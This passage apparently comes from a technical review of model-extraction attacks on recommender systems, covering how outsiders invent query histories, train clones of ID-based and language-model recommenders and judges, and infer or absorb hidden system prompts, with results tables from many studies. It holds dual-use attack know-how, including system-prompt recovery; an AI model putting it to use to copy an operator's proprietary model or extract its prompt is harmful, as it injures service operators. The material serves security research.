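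Zhang and Liu tested this on NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, three neural networks that read a history as a sequence of item numbers. With 5,000 invented histories and a 10% sample, Agreement@10 averaged 0.643 across films, Steam and beauty products, compared with 0.570 when they reran Yue and colleagues' method. They had also changed how the clone trains, but that change alone raised the average only to 0.581, so most of the improvement came from the choice of histories.

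The gain was concentrated in beauty products, where agreement with BERT4Rec rose from 0.285 to 0.520. A 1% sample of the real data was enough to reach 0.508. The budget of 5,000 includes only invented histories, but sorting the real ones also takes queries, and a tenth of the Steam data is about 33,000 users.

### Inventing histories from nothing

An outsider with no real data has to make up every user history. People who clone text classifiers can query them with any public text. Yue and colleagues point out that this does not work for ID-based recommenders, because item 412 in one shop's catalogue has no counterpart in another's.

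Their simplest approach fills each history with items drawn at random from the catalogue. The alternative, which they call "autoregressive", grows a history out of the original's own answers:

1. Start with one random item and ask the original for its top 100.
2. Pick an item from that list at random.
3. Add it to the history and ask again, until the history is long enough.

These histories resemble those of a user who always clicks on something the service suggests. Yue and colleagues reasoned that a sequential recommender has learned which items follow which, so its suggestions should reproduce the patterns in its training data. Across nine combinations of original and data set, Agreement@10 averaged 0.574 with these histories and 0.452 with random ones.

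Random histories still did better in one case, NARM on beauty products, with 0.511 against 0.425. A user who only clicks on suggestions stays among the items the original tends to suggest, and in a catalogue of 54,542 products most items never come up. Random histories look nothing like real behaviour, but they reach the whole catalogue. Much of the later work on this problem has tried to combine realistic behaviour with broad coverage.

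The original's training data also limit how closely a clone can match it. Yue and colleagues trimmed the beauty data to products and users with at least five records, then six, seven and eight, and the clone's agreement with SASRec rose from 0.651 to 0.791. They attribute this to denser data, although trimming also shrinks the catalogue, which leaves the clone fewer items to learn. Increasing the query budget brought fast gains at first, then very small ones.

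Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sim4Rec*, trained a neural network to write the histories. They first built a set of histories step by step. They made an item less likely to be picked the more often it had already appeared in the set, so that unpopular items would also be picked, and they halved the weight of any item already in the current history. The network learned to write histories like these. They then rewarded it for histories on which the original and the clone disagreed, while training the clone to remove the disagreement. This was meant to avoid using queries on questions the clone already answers correctly.

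With 1,000 histories, Sim4Rec's Agreement@10 averaged 0.524 over twelve combinations of original, clone and data set, compared with 0.400 for Yue and colleagues' method and 0.295 for random histories. The gain depended heavily on the original. Agreement rose from 0.689 to 0.710 when both models were NARM and the data were films, and from 0.354 to 0.644 when a NARM clone imitated SASRec.

Wang, Su and colleagues then removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. Without the first stage, in which the generator learns from corrected histories, agreement fell by 0.147 on average. Without the search for disagreements, it fell by 0.065. A generator that only looked for disagreement drifted towards histories unlike any real user's, and matching the original on such histories does little to improve a clone.

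### A language model in the role of the user

*LLM4MEA*, by Zhao, Jing and colleagues, replaces the random pick from the list with a choice by a language model. The originals are still ID-based, but the language model reads the items' titles. For a film service, the procedure would go like this:

1. The program sends the history so far to the original, which returns its top 100.
2. The program shuffles the list.
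3. If the history has grown long, the program keeps only its first and last few titles. This saves tokens, and language models use long inputs poorly.
4. It shows the language model the shortened history and the shuffled list, and asks it to choose as a user with particular tastes would. A cheaper version asks for several titles at once.
5. It adds the choice to the history and returns to the first step.
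6. When the history reaches a set length, the language model writes a summary of the tastes it shows, such as a liking for tense science fiction. Every later request includes that summary.
7. After generating these histories, the program adds a batch of random ones, and the clone trains on the original's lists for both.

The summary in step 6 corrects for drift. Each choice affects the next list, so one odd pick can shift the following recommendations towards romantic comedies, leaving the simulated viewer with mostly romantic comedies to choose from. A fixed description keeps the choices consistent. How much it helps is unknown, because the published comparison has no version without it.

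Shuffling corrects for position bias. When the team showed the model 100 unrelated beauty products, 70% of its choices came from the first 30 positions. Without shuffling, its histories would reflect the original's ranking more than any consistent taste. Shuffling improved Agreement@10 by about 4% on average.

The random histories correct for the narrow range of items that the original recommends. The team adds enough of them to cover an expected 90% of the catalogue, which takes about 2.3 random draws per item. For beauty products, that is about 126,000 draws. If each history is 50 items long, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, random histories take up half of a 5,000-history budget. For Steam's smaller catalogue, the share is about an eighth.

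These random histories did most of the work. Averaged over three originals and three data sets, Agreement@10 with 5,000 histories was as follows.

| Histories | Agreement@10 |
|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues' step-by-step method | 0.565 |
| Language model as user, no random histories | 0.595 |
| Random histories only | 0.627 |
| Language model as user, list not shuffled, plus random histories | 0.672 |
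| The full method | 0.697 |
| A sample of the original's real histories | 0.714 |

The full method comes close to what real histories achieve. But the language model alone improved on the step-by-step method by only 0.03, and adding random histories improved it by another 0.10. There is no test of the step-by-step method with random histories and no language model, so the language model's contribution is hard to judge. Swapping GPT-4o-mini for open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made little difference, which also suggests that choosing histories cleverly is not what matters most. Random items may also explain Zhang and Liu's gains on beauty products, since their method mixes them in too.

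Random histories alone scored higher than the full method for BERT4Rec on beauty products (0.701 against 0.674) and on Amazon video games (0.564 against 0.512). Generating the histories for one beauty recommender cost $7.69 when the language model chose five items at a time and about $38 when it chose one at a time.

### Changing the clone as well as the queries

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, also generate interactions without real data, but pay as much attention to the clone's design. They found that many clones fit the invented interactions too closely and then generalise badly. Their method, DBGRME, instead uses a graph convolution, which treats users and items as points in a network, links each user to the items they have chosen, and computes each point's vector partly from its neighbours' vectors.

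On LightGCN, a conventional recommender, DBGRME did 17.4% better without real histories than the version of Zhu and colleagues' method that uses real histories and queries. The clone had an advantage because it was a graph convolution model, like LightGCN. In experiments by Yue, Sim4Rec and LLM4MEA, clones tended to agree better with originals of the same type, so an outsider who does not know the original's design should expect less agreement.

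### Comparing results between studies

The five studies below all tested ID-based originals, and their scores do not form a single ranking.

| Study | Originals | Data sets | Histories sent | Agreement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec | Films, Steam, beauty | 5,000 | 0.574 | 0.452, random histories |
| Zhu and colleagues | BPR, NCF, LMF | Films, groceries, Steam | One request per known user | 0.736 (top 50) | 0.485, no queries |
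| Zhang and Liu | NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec | Films, Steam, beauty | 5,000 | 0.643 | 0.570, step-by-step |
| Wang, Su and colleagues | NARM, SASRec | Films, Steam, beauty | 1,000 | 0.524 | 0.400, step-by-step |
| Zhao, Jing and colleagues | NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec | Beauty, video games, Steam | 5,000 | 0.697 | 0.565, step-by-step |

Only results in the same row of the table can be safely compared. Yue and colleagues reported an Agreement@10 of 0.043 for a BERT4Rec clone trained on 5,000 random histories of beauty products. Zhao, Jing and colleagues reported 0.701 for what looks like the same experiment. Neither paper explains the gap, which is far larger than any improvement in the table. The two groups may have measured agreement over different sets of items.

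### When the original is a language model

None of these experiments compared ways of choosing queries on a language-model recommender. The nearest evidence comes from PUDA, the method of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, which queries such a recommender with altered copies of real histories. As the outsider's share of real histories grew from 10% to 30%, the clones agreed more with the original on all three data sets, though they still matched the items at the very top of the list poorly. That fits the pattern for ID-based systems, where real data help. The rest of this section is inference.

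A language-model recommender takes text as input, which removes the obstacle that Yue and colleagues described. *Alien* is the same film on every service, so public viewing histories from one could serve as questions for another. The two catalogues would overlap only in part, but that may be enough. Zhu and colleagues found that other customers' histories noticeably helped their ID-based clones even when only a small share of the items matched. However, both models may have memorised the public histories, which would make the clone look better in tests than it is.

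Text input also allows queries that an ID-based system cannot process, such as a request for something like *Alien* but funnier, or a history containing a film the service does not stock. Someone with only an ordinary account, who can click but not type, could not send these queries.

Random histories should matter less for a clone that starts as a language model, because it has already read about many of the items. An ID-based clone knows nothing about a product until it appears in a query or an answer, which is why covering the catalogue was so valuable for beauty products. *TALLRec*'s results also suggest that prior knowledge helps, since it learned something about people's tastes from 64 examples, when conventional models were still close to guessing. But that experiment measured accuracy, not agreement with another recommender. Prior knowledge also doesn't include what is peculiar to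 this operator, such as a preference for its own productions or a rule against repeating a director. The clone has to learn that from the queries, and random histories may be a poor way to reveal it.

Some replies will name items outside the catalogue. In the test by Zheng and colleagues described earlier, more than a third of GPT-5.4's answers were malformed or named something that was not on the list. A history built step by step could therefore include a film the service doesn't have, and every later question would build on it. Dropping invalid replies wastes the queries that produced them. Keeping them trains the clone to copy the original's mistakes, which is correct if the aim is fidelity, but they are useless for extending a history.

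Each answer from a language-model recommender will probably reveal less and cost more than one from the ID-based originals, which returned 100 items after every click. A language-model recommender writes out each list separately and usually shows a short one. If it picks ten items from 20 known candidates, the list carries at most 39 bits, about a fortieth of the maximum for a top-100 list from the beauty catalogue. A written explanation could make up some of the difference. From "Because you watched *Alien*", the outsider can learn which part of the history mattered, provided the explanation is accurate.

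LLM4MEA's simulated user may also produce narrower histories than a real customer would if its language model comes from the same family as the recommender's. Both models may be biased towards the same well-known titles, so the simulated user would keep choosing what the recommender is most likely to suggest. Shuffling the list would not prevent this, because the shared bias is towards certain titles, not their positions.

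## Fine-tuning a model on the original's recommendations

Once the original's answers are collected, the simplest way to build a clone is supervised fine-tuning of an open language model on them. Researchers often copy general chatbots this way, but no published study appears to have cloned a language-model recommender by fine-tuning alone.

In the closest work, PUDA, Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a clone of a language-model recommender, but they also searched for a prompt that reproduced its behaviour, so their results do not show what fine-tuning achieves by itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, used distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, to build a reference model for recommenders based on T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA 3. Their aim was to find out whose records the recommenders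 had learned from, not to reproduce the recommendation lists. Wang, Cui and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, use LLM4MEA as an example of model extraction, but the recommenders it copied were ID-based.

The best figures for plain fine-tuning come from a related task. In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) cloned language models that act as judges, scoring or ranking other models' answers. Ranking answers to a question resembles ranking films for a viewer, except that the outsider writes the judge's instructions and so knows the whole prompt. A recommender with a hidden prompt would probably be harder to copy. As a baseline, the team put randomly chosen questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the verdicts. Across the four judges and two sets of questions, the clone's accuracy ranged from 0.50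 to 0.70 for ranking several answers and from 0.42 to 0.83 for picking the better of two.

### Building the training pairs

Each query and the original's answer become one training example. Zhang, Peng and colleagues, who trained models on recommendation data to study leaked benchmarks, used a plain template that lists the titles in a user's history, asks for the next item and ends with that item's title. For the viewer who watched *Alien*, *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*, the final title would be *Aliens*, because the original recommended it. Ordinary recommender training differs only in that the final title is whatever the viewer watched next.

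The outsider also sets some queries aside, so that they can measure Agreement@k on histories the clone has not trained on.

During training, the clone reads the history and predicts the answer one token at a time, always seeing the original's earlier tokens. If the answer y has n tokens and x is the text before it, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/n) × [log p_θ(y₁ | x) + log p_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p_θ(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_{n−1})]

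Suppose the title has three tokens and the clone gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which average 0.34. The clone's probability of writing the complete title is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The sum covers only the answer. Training software "masks" the tokens of x, so the clone takes them as input but its predictions of them do not count toward the loss. Without the mask, a history of 20 four-token titles followed by a four-token answer would supply 80 of the 84 tokens in the loss. Training would then mostly teach the clone to predict histories that the outsider wrote or collected.

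The first token accounts for two thirds of the loss in the example and usually determines which film the clone recommends. After "Total", the next token is almost certain to be "Recall". The loss can therefore fall because the clone gets better at completing titles, even if its choices hardly improve. Agreement with the original on the held-out histories is a better measure of progress.

### Training the clone cheaply

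Most fine-tuned recommenders use LoRA, the method that let *TALLRec* train on one consumer graphics card. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. A 4,096 × 4,096 W contains about 16.8 million numbers. At a typical rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Recommender researchers use both LoRA and full training. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) considers only LoRA, while *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes training every weight. Sun and colleagues compared the two for cloning judges, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and found similar accuracy. They chose LoRA for most of their experiments because it needs much less computing power.

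### Keeping the clone to real items

A language model can recommend a film that does not exist. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, more than a third of GPT-5.4's answers were invalid, but models the team fine-tuned for the task did better than GPT-5.4 once invalid answers counted as misses. A clone trained on titles the original recommended will therefore probably recommend real titles most of the time, but training does not guarantee it.

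A program can enforce the rule while the clone writes. It stores the catalogue's titles as a tree of tokens and, at each step, gives zero probability to any token that does not continue a real title. Suppose only *The Terminator* and *The Thing* begin with "The". If, after writing "The", the clone gives "Terminator" a probability of 0.5 and "Thing" 0.1, the program discards the other 0.4 and rescales these two to 0.83 and 0.17.

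The same probabilities can produce a ranked list. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws* gave a fine-tuned model a viewer's history and 100 candidate films, with the right film at a random position, and asked it to name one. It then ranked the films by the model's output probabilities. A clone trained only to name one film at a time could produce a top-ten list in the same way. However, a clone of a live service would have to rank the whole catalogue, because the candidate set is hidden.

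Restricting the clone's output to the catalog can lower fidelity slightly if the original recommends items outside it, because the clone can never match those answers. A tester should count how often that happens.

### One item or the whole list

Training on the first item alone is simple but discards most of the information in the answer.

Another option is to split a list of ten recommended films into ten training pairs, each with the same history and one of the films. The loss is then lowest when the clone gives each film a probability of 0.1, so it learns which films belong on the list but not their order.

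Training on the whole list as one text preserves the order of the recommendations. The clone learns the probability of *Aliens*, then of *Total Recall* given *Aliens*, then of *RoboCop* given both. But if the original put *Total Recall* second, the loss penalizes *RoboCop* there as much as *Notting Hill*, even though *RoboCop* was third on the list. An early mistake can also lead to later ones, because the clone continues from the original's titles in training but from its own in use.

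An outsider could combine formats, but Sun and colleagues found that the order of training matters. They trained their clones on scores, then on comparisons between two answers, then on rankings, and finished with a round that mixed all three. Without the last round, a clone of GPT-5.4 gave the judge's exact score for 27.3% of answers instead of 38.3%, because training on the later formats had overwritten what it had learned from scores.

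### Size, family and number of examples

A clone can be much smaller than the original. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to copy GPT-3.5-turbo, which they took to be more than 20 times larger. The performance gap was under 1% on some tasks, such as summarisation, but remained wide on translation.

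In the judge experiments, larger Qwen3 clones generally did better. The gains in choosing between two answers shrank once the clone reached 4 billion parameters, while scoring and ranking benefited more from size. A clone of a recommender has to rank, so it may need to be larger than a clone that answers yes or no, such as one built like *TALLRec*.

The effect of the clone's model family is harder to isolate. With plain fine-tuning, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranked answers more accurately than a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in all eight comparisons, but the two differ in both size and family. ID-based clones tended to agree better with originals of their own type. It is an open question whether a clone of a Llama-based recommender does better if it is also a Llama model. The clone can come from a different family than the original because it trains on text, so the two models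 can split titles into different tokens.

The evidence on how many examples a clone needs comes from other tasks:

- Liang and colleagues used fewer than 100 queries per task, because their clones learned quickly from a few examples and improved only slightly after that.
- Sun and colleagues varied their budget from 0.5% to 10% of a pool of questions. At 0.5%, the clone already picked the better of two answers more than 70% of the time. Accuracy kept rising with the budget, more so for pairs and rankings than for scores.
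- *Data-efficient Fine-tuning for LLM-based Recommendation* (2024) recommends training a language-model recommender on a selected 1% of the available examples, which performed about as well as all of them and cut the training cost by over 94%.

The last result is about real recommenders, but it measures how well they predict people's choices, not how well they copy another system. The method also uses a small conventional recommender to find the most important examples in a set that already has answers. An outsider would have to query the original system to get those answers, so the method would save computing time but not queries.

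Tests on translation and common-sense questions probably make small sets of training examples look more effective than they would be for cloning a recommender. The clone's base model can already translate, so a few examples mostly teach it what kind of answer to give. A recommender's behaviour also depends on thousands of separate items, and 64 top-ten lists can mention at most 640 of them.

### What one answer per question leaves out

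In the earlier example, the original puts *Aliens* first 60% of the time and *Predator* first 40%. A single query returns only one of these results, so the training pair doesn't show how confident the original was.

Plain fine-tuning can in principle recover the original's probabilities, here 0.6 and 0.4, because with enough answers the loss is lowest when the clone's probabilities match them. The average loss then stops at 0.67 (for titles of one token), not zero, because nobody can predict a random draw. Liang and colleagues argue more generally that, with enough samples, plain fine-tuning and their own method lead to the same result. But asking the same question repeatedly uses up the budget, and an estimate of a 60–40 split from ten answers would still typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

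With few answers to train on, the clone may instead memorise the random draws. Among 1,000 viewers with similar tastes, about 400 will have *Predator* as their training answer for reasons unrelated to their histories. A clone that memorises these draws will match the original's next answers less often than one that always recommends *Aliens*. Liang and colleagues call this "preference overfitting", where a clone fits the specific responses it saw and does badly on new questions.

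The hidden order of the candidates adds another kind of noise. The clone isn't given the candidate list, so it can't distinguish a film that ranked high because of its position in the list from one that ranked high because it suited the viewer.

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain loss or its training labels. *BAHSD* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the original's confidence directly. The table lists what each replacement requires and where its designers tested it.

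| Method | What the original must return | What the method tries to keep | Originals in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking loss (Yue and colleagues) | Ranked list | Order of the items | ID-based recommenders |
| Value-based distillation (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Ranked list | Order, with more weight at the top | ID-based recommenders |
| Reliability-weighted distillation (Zhou, Wu and colleagues) | A score for every item | Confidence, where it seems trustworthy | ID-based recommenders |
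| Smoothed ordinal labels (Sun and colleagues) | A score for each option | Closeness of neighbouring scores | Language-model judges |
| Reinforcement-style training (Liang and colleagues) | Text | General behaviour, not single answers | General chatbots |

None of these tests used a language-model recommender as the original.

### Learning from the order of the list

Yue and colleagues trained their ID-based clones with a pairwise ranking loss. The clone gives every item in the catalogue a score, and training changes the scores until they put the items in the original's order. Let s_j be the clone's score for the item that the original ranked j-th, and n_j its score for a randomly drawn item. In the notation of Zhang, Li and colleagues, slightly simplified, the loss is

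L_pair = average of max(0, s_{j+1} − s_j + δ₁) + average of max(0, n_j − s_j + δ₂)

The first part is zero when each item scores higher than the next one by at least the margin δ₁. The second is zero when each listed item scores higher than the random item it is compared with by at least δ₂.

For example, the original might recommend *Aliens*, *Total Recall* and *RoboCop*, in that order, while the clone scores them 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9. Both margins are 0.5. *Aliens* leads *Total Recall* by only 0.2, which adds 0.3 to the loss, and *Total Recall* trails *RoboCop* by 0.1, which adds 0.6. The first part of the loss is the average of these, 0.45. If the randomly chosen films paired with the three score 0.5, 0.4 and 1.6, only the last is too close to its listed film, and the second part is 0.2/3, or about 0.07. The total loss is 0.52, and most of it comes from the two films in the wrong order.

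Value-based distillation adds a target for how much each position matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues give position j a value of α^(j−1), with α = 0.97, then divide the values by a temperature of 0.5 and convert them to probabilities. They train the clone on a mixture of the pairwise loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the clone's probabilities are from these targets.

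They tested it with three ID-based originals on films, Steam games and beauty products. The table shows averages over the nine combinations.

| How the clone trained | Agreement@1 | Agreement@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues' pairwise loss | 0.506 | 0.574 |
| A combination of two ranking losses | 0.501 | 0.595 |
| Value-based distillation | 0.553 | 0.627 |

The new method had the highest agreement in all nine cases, but its lead varied. For NARM on beauty products, Agreement@10 was 0.468, against 0.381 with the pairwise loss. For SASRec on the same products, it was 0.433, against 0.423.

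Zhang, Li and colleagues' explanation is that people pay most attention to the top of a list, and that the clone should too. Their settings fit this poorly, since α = 0.97 gives a list of three films almost equal target probabilities (0.353, 0.333 and 0.314). A smaller α puts more weight on the first items, but lowering it to 0.7 reduced Agreement@1 from 0.601 to roughly 0.51 for NARM on films. The benefit may come mainly from raising the probability of all the listed items together. Their test of the method's separate parts does not settle the question, because it measured how well attacks prepared on the clone worked, not agreement.

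Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, compared six ranking losses on three conventional recommenders and found that the choice hardly changed how well the clone matched the original. They concluded that any reasonably effective loss is good enough. Zhang and Liu's gains, described earlier, also came mostly from better queries rather than from the loss.

Using these losses to train a language-model clone would take more computation. An ID-based clone scores the entire catalogue at once, whereas a language model must process each title as text. A ranking loss over ten listed and ten random films would mean evaluating 20 titles for every history, instead of one list. Researchers could get 45 pairs from each list of ten without more queries. But for judges, Sun and colleagues found that preferences inferred from other formats matched a direct comparison only about 89% to 95% of the time on average.

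### Weighting answers by reliability

*BAHSD* assumes an unusually open black box that returns a score for every item in the catalogue. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that SASRec and BERT4Rec concentrated their predictions on a few items for users with long histories and spread them almost evenly for users with short ones. They regard the first pattern as overconfidence and the second as noise, and designed a loss to copy less of both.

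The method asks the original about each history three times, once in full and twice with the end cut off, for example after 75% and 50% of the items. Training then combines three terms:

1. The clone matches the original's probabilities on all three versions, after a temperature has softened them, and also matches the order of the items. When the original's probabilities are flat, the first of these has little effect and the order matters more.
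2. The clone's predictions from the two shortened histories have to resemble each other, which discourages it from reacting strongly to a single item.
3. The clone's internal summary of the history moves towards the original's top item and away from 256 random ones.

The method does not calculate how reliable the original is for each user. It uses one temperature for everyone in a data set, and any adjustment between users comes from the shape of the scores.

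The published results are accuracy figures. The table gives Recall@10, another name for HR@10, with each hidden item ranked among 100.

| Original and data set | Original | *BAHSD* clone | Best other clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, beauty products | 0.493 | 0.525 | 0.488 |
| BERT4Rec, beauty products | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.355 |
| SASRec, films | 0.827 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| BERT4Rec, films | 0.794 | 0.767 | 0.782 |

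The method does clearly better on beauty products, where most histories are short, and slightly worse on films. In the first row, the clone predicts people's choices better than the original does, so its lists must differ from the original's for some users. Without figures for how closely the two sets of lists match, it is unclear whether the method makes a more faithful clone or just a better recommender.

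The paper's largest claim, an 81% gain for users with short histories, is also misattributed. The gain is reported in the text as SASRec's, but in the tables it is BERT4Rec's on beauty products, where recall rose from 0.247 with value-based distillation to 0.448. SASRec's recall rose from 0.469 to 0.505. On films, for the fifth of users with the longest histories, the BERT4Rec clone had a recall of 0.610, lower than the original's 0.689 and the 0.650 of a clone trained with the pairwise loss.

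### Labels that recognise near misses

The judges in Sun and colleagues' experiments gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. Under the plain loss, if the judge gave a 7, the clone is equally wrong whether it says 6 or 1. The team instead spread part of the label over nearby scores, using a bell-shaped curve centred on the judge's score:

new label = (1 − λ) × (all weight on 7) + λ × (bell curve around 7)

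With λ = 0.1 and a curve that puts 0.4 on 7, 0.25 on each of 6 and 8, and 0.05 on each of 5 and 9, the label for 7 becomes 0.94. The scores 6 and 8 get 0.025 each, and 5 and 9 get 0.005 each. The clone adjusts λ during training.

When the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cloned GPT-5.4, the smoothed labels raised its accuracy at ranking answers from 0.593 to 0.634 on one set of questions and from 0.602 to 0.635 on the other. They changed its accuracy at picking the better of two answers by only about 0.01. The full method also chose its questions more carefully than the baseline, but its ranking accuracy here was barely higher than that of plain fine-tuning (0.634 against 0.630). Averaged over all judges and clones, it beat the strongest competing method by 0.024 on ranking, 0.064 on pairs and 0.094 on exact scores.

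A recommender that shows a "match" percentage next to each film would provide the same kind of label, but most show only the order. An outsider could spread some of the label for the second position over the films in first and third place, which would give *RoboCop* the partial credit that the plain loss does not. This is untested, and the small gain on rankings suggests that any improvement would be modest.

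### Reinforcement-style training

Liang and colleagues built their method, LoRD, to avoid training the clone only on the original's exact words. It uses the clone's own answers as well:

1. The clone writes two answers to a question.
2. After an update, the program checks how the probability of each answer has changed. It treats the one that gained more as the preferred answer, on the theory that it lies closer to the original's.
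3. If neither the preferred answer's probability nor its gain passes a set threshold, the program uses the original's answer in its place.
4. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A second, capped term raises the original's answer relative to the rejected one, so that the clone does not drift away.

The loss before its final rescaling is

L = log[P(rejected) / P(preferred)] + clip(log[P(rejected) / P(original's answer)])

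Suppose a film recommender answered *Aliens* and its clone answered *Predator* and *Notting Hill*. Training the clone towards *Aliens* would probably also make *Predator* more likely, so *Predator* would become the preferred answer of the two. This could help the clone learn a viewer's general taste from fewer queries, but could also teach the clone to recommend *Predator* where the original never would.

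With GPT-3.5-turbo as the original and 64 queries, a clone trained with LoRD correctly answered 78.5% of a set of common-sense questions about the physical world, against 76.0% with plain fine-tuning. The original scored 82.8% and the untrained clone 62.2%. With 16 queries, LoRD did better than plain fine-tuning at translating from Finnish, with a BLEU-4 score (overlap with a reference translation) of 0.196 against 0.173. Its lead in translating from Czech, 0.249 against 0.245, was within the variation between runs. There was no statistical difference between the two methods on summarisation. These figures measure how well the clone did the task, not how often it gave the original's answer.

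Sun and colleagues later found the opposite when they used LoRD to clone judges. It did worse than plain fine-tuning on most measures, and sometimes far worse. For GPT-5.4 and the Qwen3 clone, accuracy at ranking answers was 0.153 with LoRD and 0.630 with plain fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues included LoRD in their benchmark of six methods, and how the methods ranked depended on the measure.

Two differences might explain the contradiction. Sun and colleagues' clones had 1 to 2 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, so their own answers were probably worse training data. A verdict is also much shorter than a translation. Two translations can both be nearly right and differ in useful ways, but a wrong score or ranking contains little worth reinforcing. A recommender's answer is a few titles, so it is more like a verdict, and the results on judges are probably the better guide.

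## Dealing with a hidden system prompt

A clone learns from user histories and the original's recommendations, but those recommendations also depend on a system prompt that the outsider cannot see. Let p(y | c, x) be the probability that the original answers y when its prompt is c and the user's input is x. If c is the same for every request, the distribution of answers depends only on x, and a clone can learn it without seeing c. If c changes between requests, the clone learns a mixture of the distributions p(y | c, x) for the different prompts.

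| What the outsider does | When it is enough | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trains without the prompt, so that the clone's weights absorb its effect | The prompt is fixed and the clone only has to copy current behaviour | There is no text to edit if the operator changes the prompt |
| Infers an instruction that produces similar behaviour | The outsider has few answers, or wants a readable guess at what the operator asked for | A good match does not identify the operator's instruction |
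| Recovers the prompt's text | The original is a general model that the outsider can also run | The text does not include anything the original learned from fine-tuning |

The evidence on recovering the text of a hidden system prompt is mixed. *Just Ask* (2026) concludes that current technology cannot keep prompts secret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that recovery gets worse as prompts become longer and more structured, and as services show less of the model's output.

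Even the exact system prompt may be of little use to a smaller clone. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write notes on how to solve mathematics problems. Putting the notes in the prompt helped that model but could make smaller Qwen3 models less accurate. The smaller models did benefit from being trained to imitate the larger one while it had the notes in its prompt.

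### Letting the weights absorb the prompt

Developers sometimes deliberately train the effects of a prompt into their own models, because a long prompt takes computing time on every request. In "context distillation", a student model learns to answer without the prompt the way a teacher model answers with it. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), early work in 2021 and 2022 used the technique to build in one fixed text, such as a persona or a list of principles.

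Ye and colleagues tried it with system prompts for answering medical questions and for safety tasks such as recognising hate speech. The teacher and student models were the same size. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and task | No prompt | With the prompt | Student without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 |
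| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 |

In all six cases, the student did better without the prompt than the original model did with it. Ye and colleagues attribute a similar result in their mathematics and game experiments to the students' extra training data. These results are good evidence that training can build the benefit of a prompt into a model's weights. They are weaker evidence that the student is a faithful copy, because a student that outperforms the original model is not answering exactly as it does.

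The students in the table trained on answers that the teacher wrote, which is close to what an outsider can do. In the team's own method, the student writes the answers and training corrects them using the teacher's token probabilities. This method scored up to about 5 points higher in five of the six cases, but an outsider who sees only text cannot use it. It also did less damage to the student's other abilities. When a 3-billion-parameter student learned the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher, training on the teacher's answers left it about 4 points less accurate on medical questions than the team's method did. Long training on one operator's answers might also reduce the general knowledge of films that a film recommender needs.

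Training on a prompted model's answers can also transfer preferences that the outsider never asked about. In "subliminal learning", a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's answers on unrelated matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students came to prefer cats when their teachers had the system prompt "You love cats". The effect was weaker when the teacher had learned its preference through fine-tuning, and the students then reached a 19.2% preference for cats. An operator's instruction to favour its own productions might therefore influence a clone even if few of the outsider's queries touched on them, though this extrapolates from general chatbots.

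### How PUDA infers an instruction

PUDA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, infers an instruction and then fine-tunes a clone under it. The outsider starts with some real users' histories and the item each user chose next. The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads these histories and choices and proposes several instructions that could have led from one to the other.
2. The clone follows each instruction on the observed histories, and a program scores the results.
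3. The instruction with the highest score, called the "elite", passes unchanged into the next round.
4. In "crossover", GPT-4o combines the two best instructions into new ones.
5. In "mutation", it rewrites some of the best instructions by changing words or structure.
6. The program scores the new set and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the highest score stops rising.

For a film service, the two best instructions might be "Predict the next film from this viewing history" and "Name the titles that best fit the viewer's favourite genre". Crossover could combine them into "Predict the next film from this viewing history, favouring the viewer's usual genre". Mutation could reword the first as "Here are a viewer's films in order. Which one comes next?"

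The score of an instruction P is

score(P) = average over the observed pairs (s, y) of f(S(P, s), y)

where s is a history, y is the item the user chose next, S(P, s) is the clone's recommendation under P, and f is a measure such as the hit ratio. Because the elite always survives, the best score cannot fall from one round to the next if scoring is consistent. The search ends after the first round that produces nothing better. This saves computation, but one unlucky round can stop the search early.

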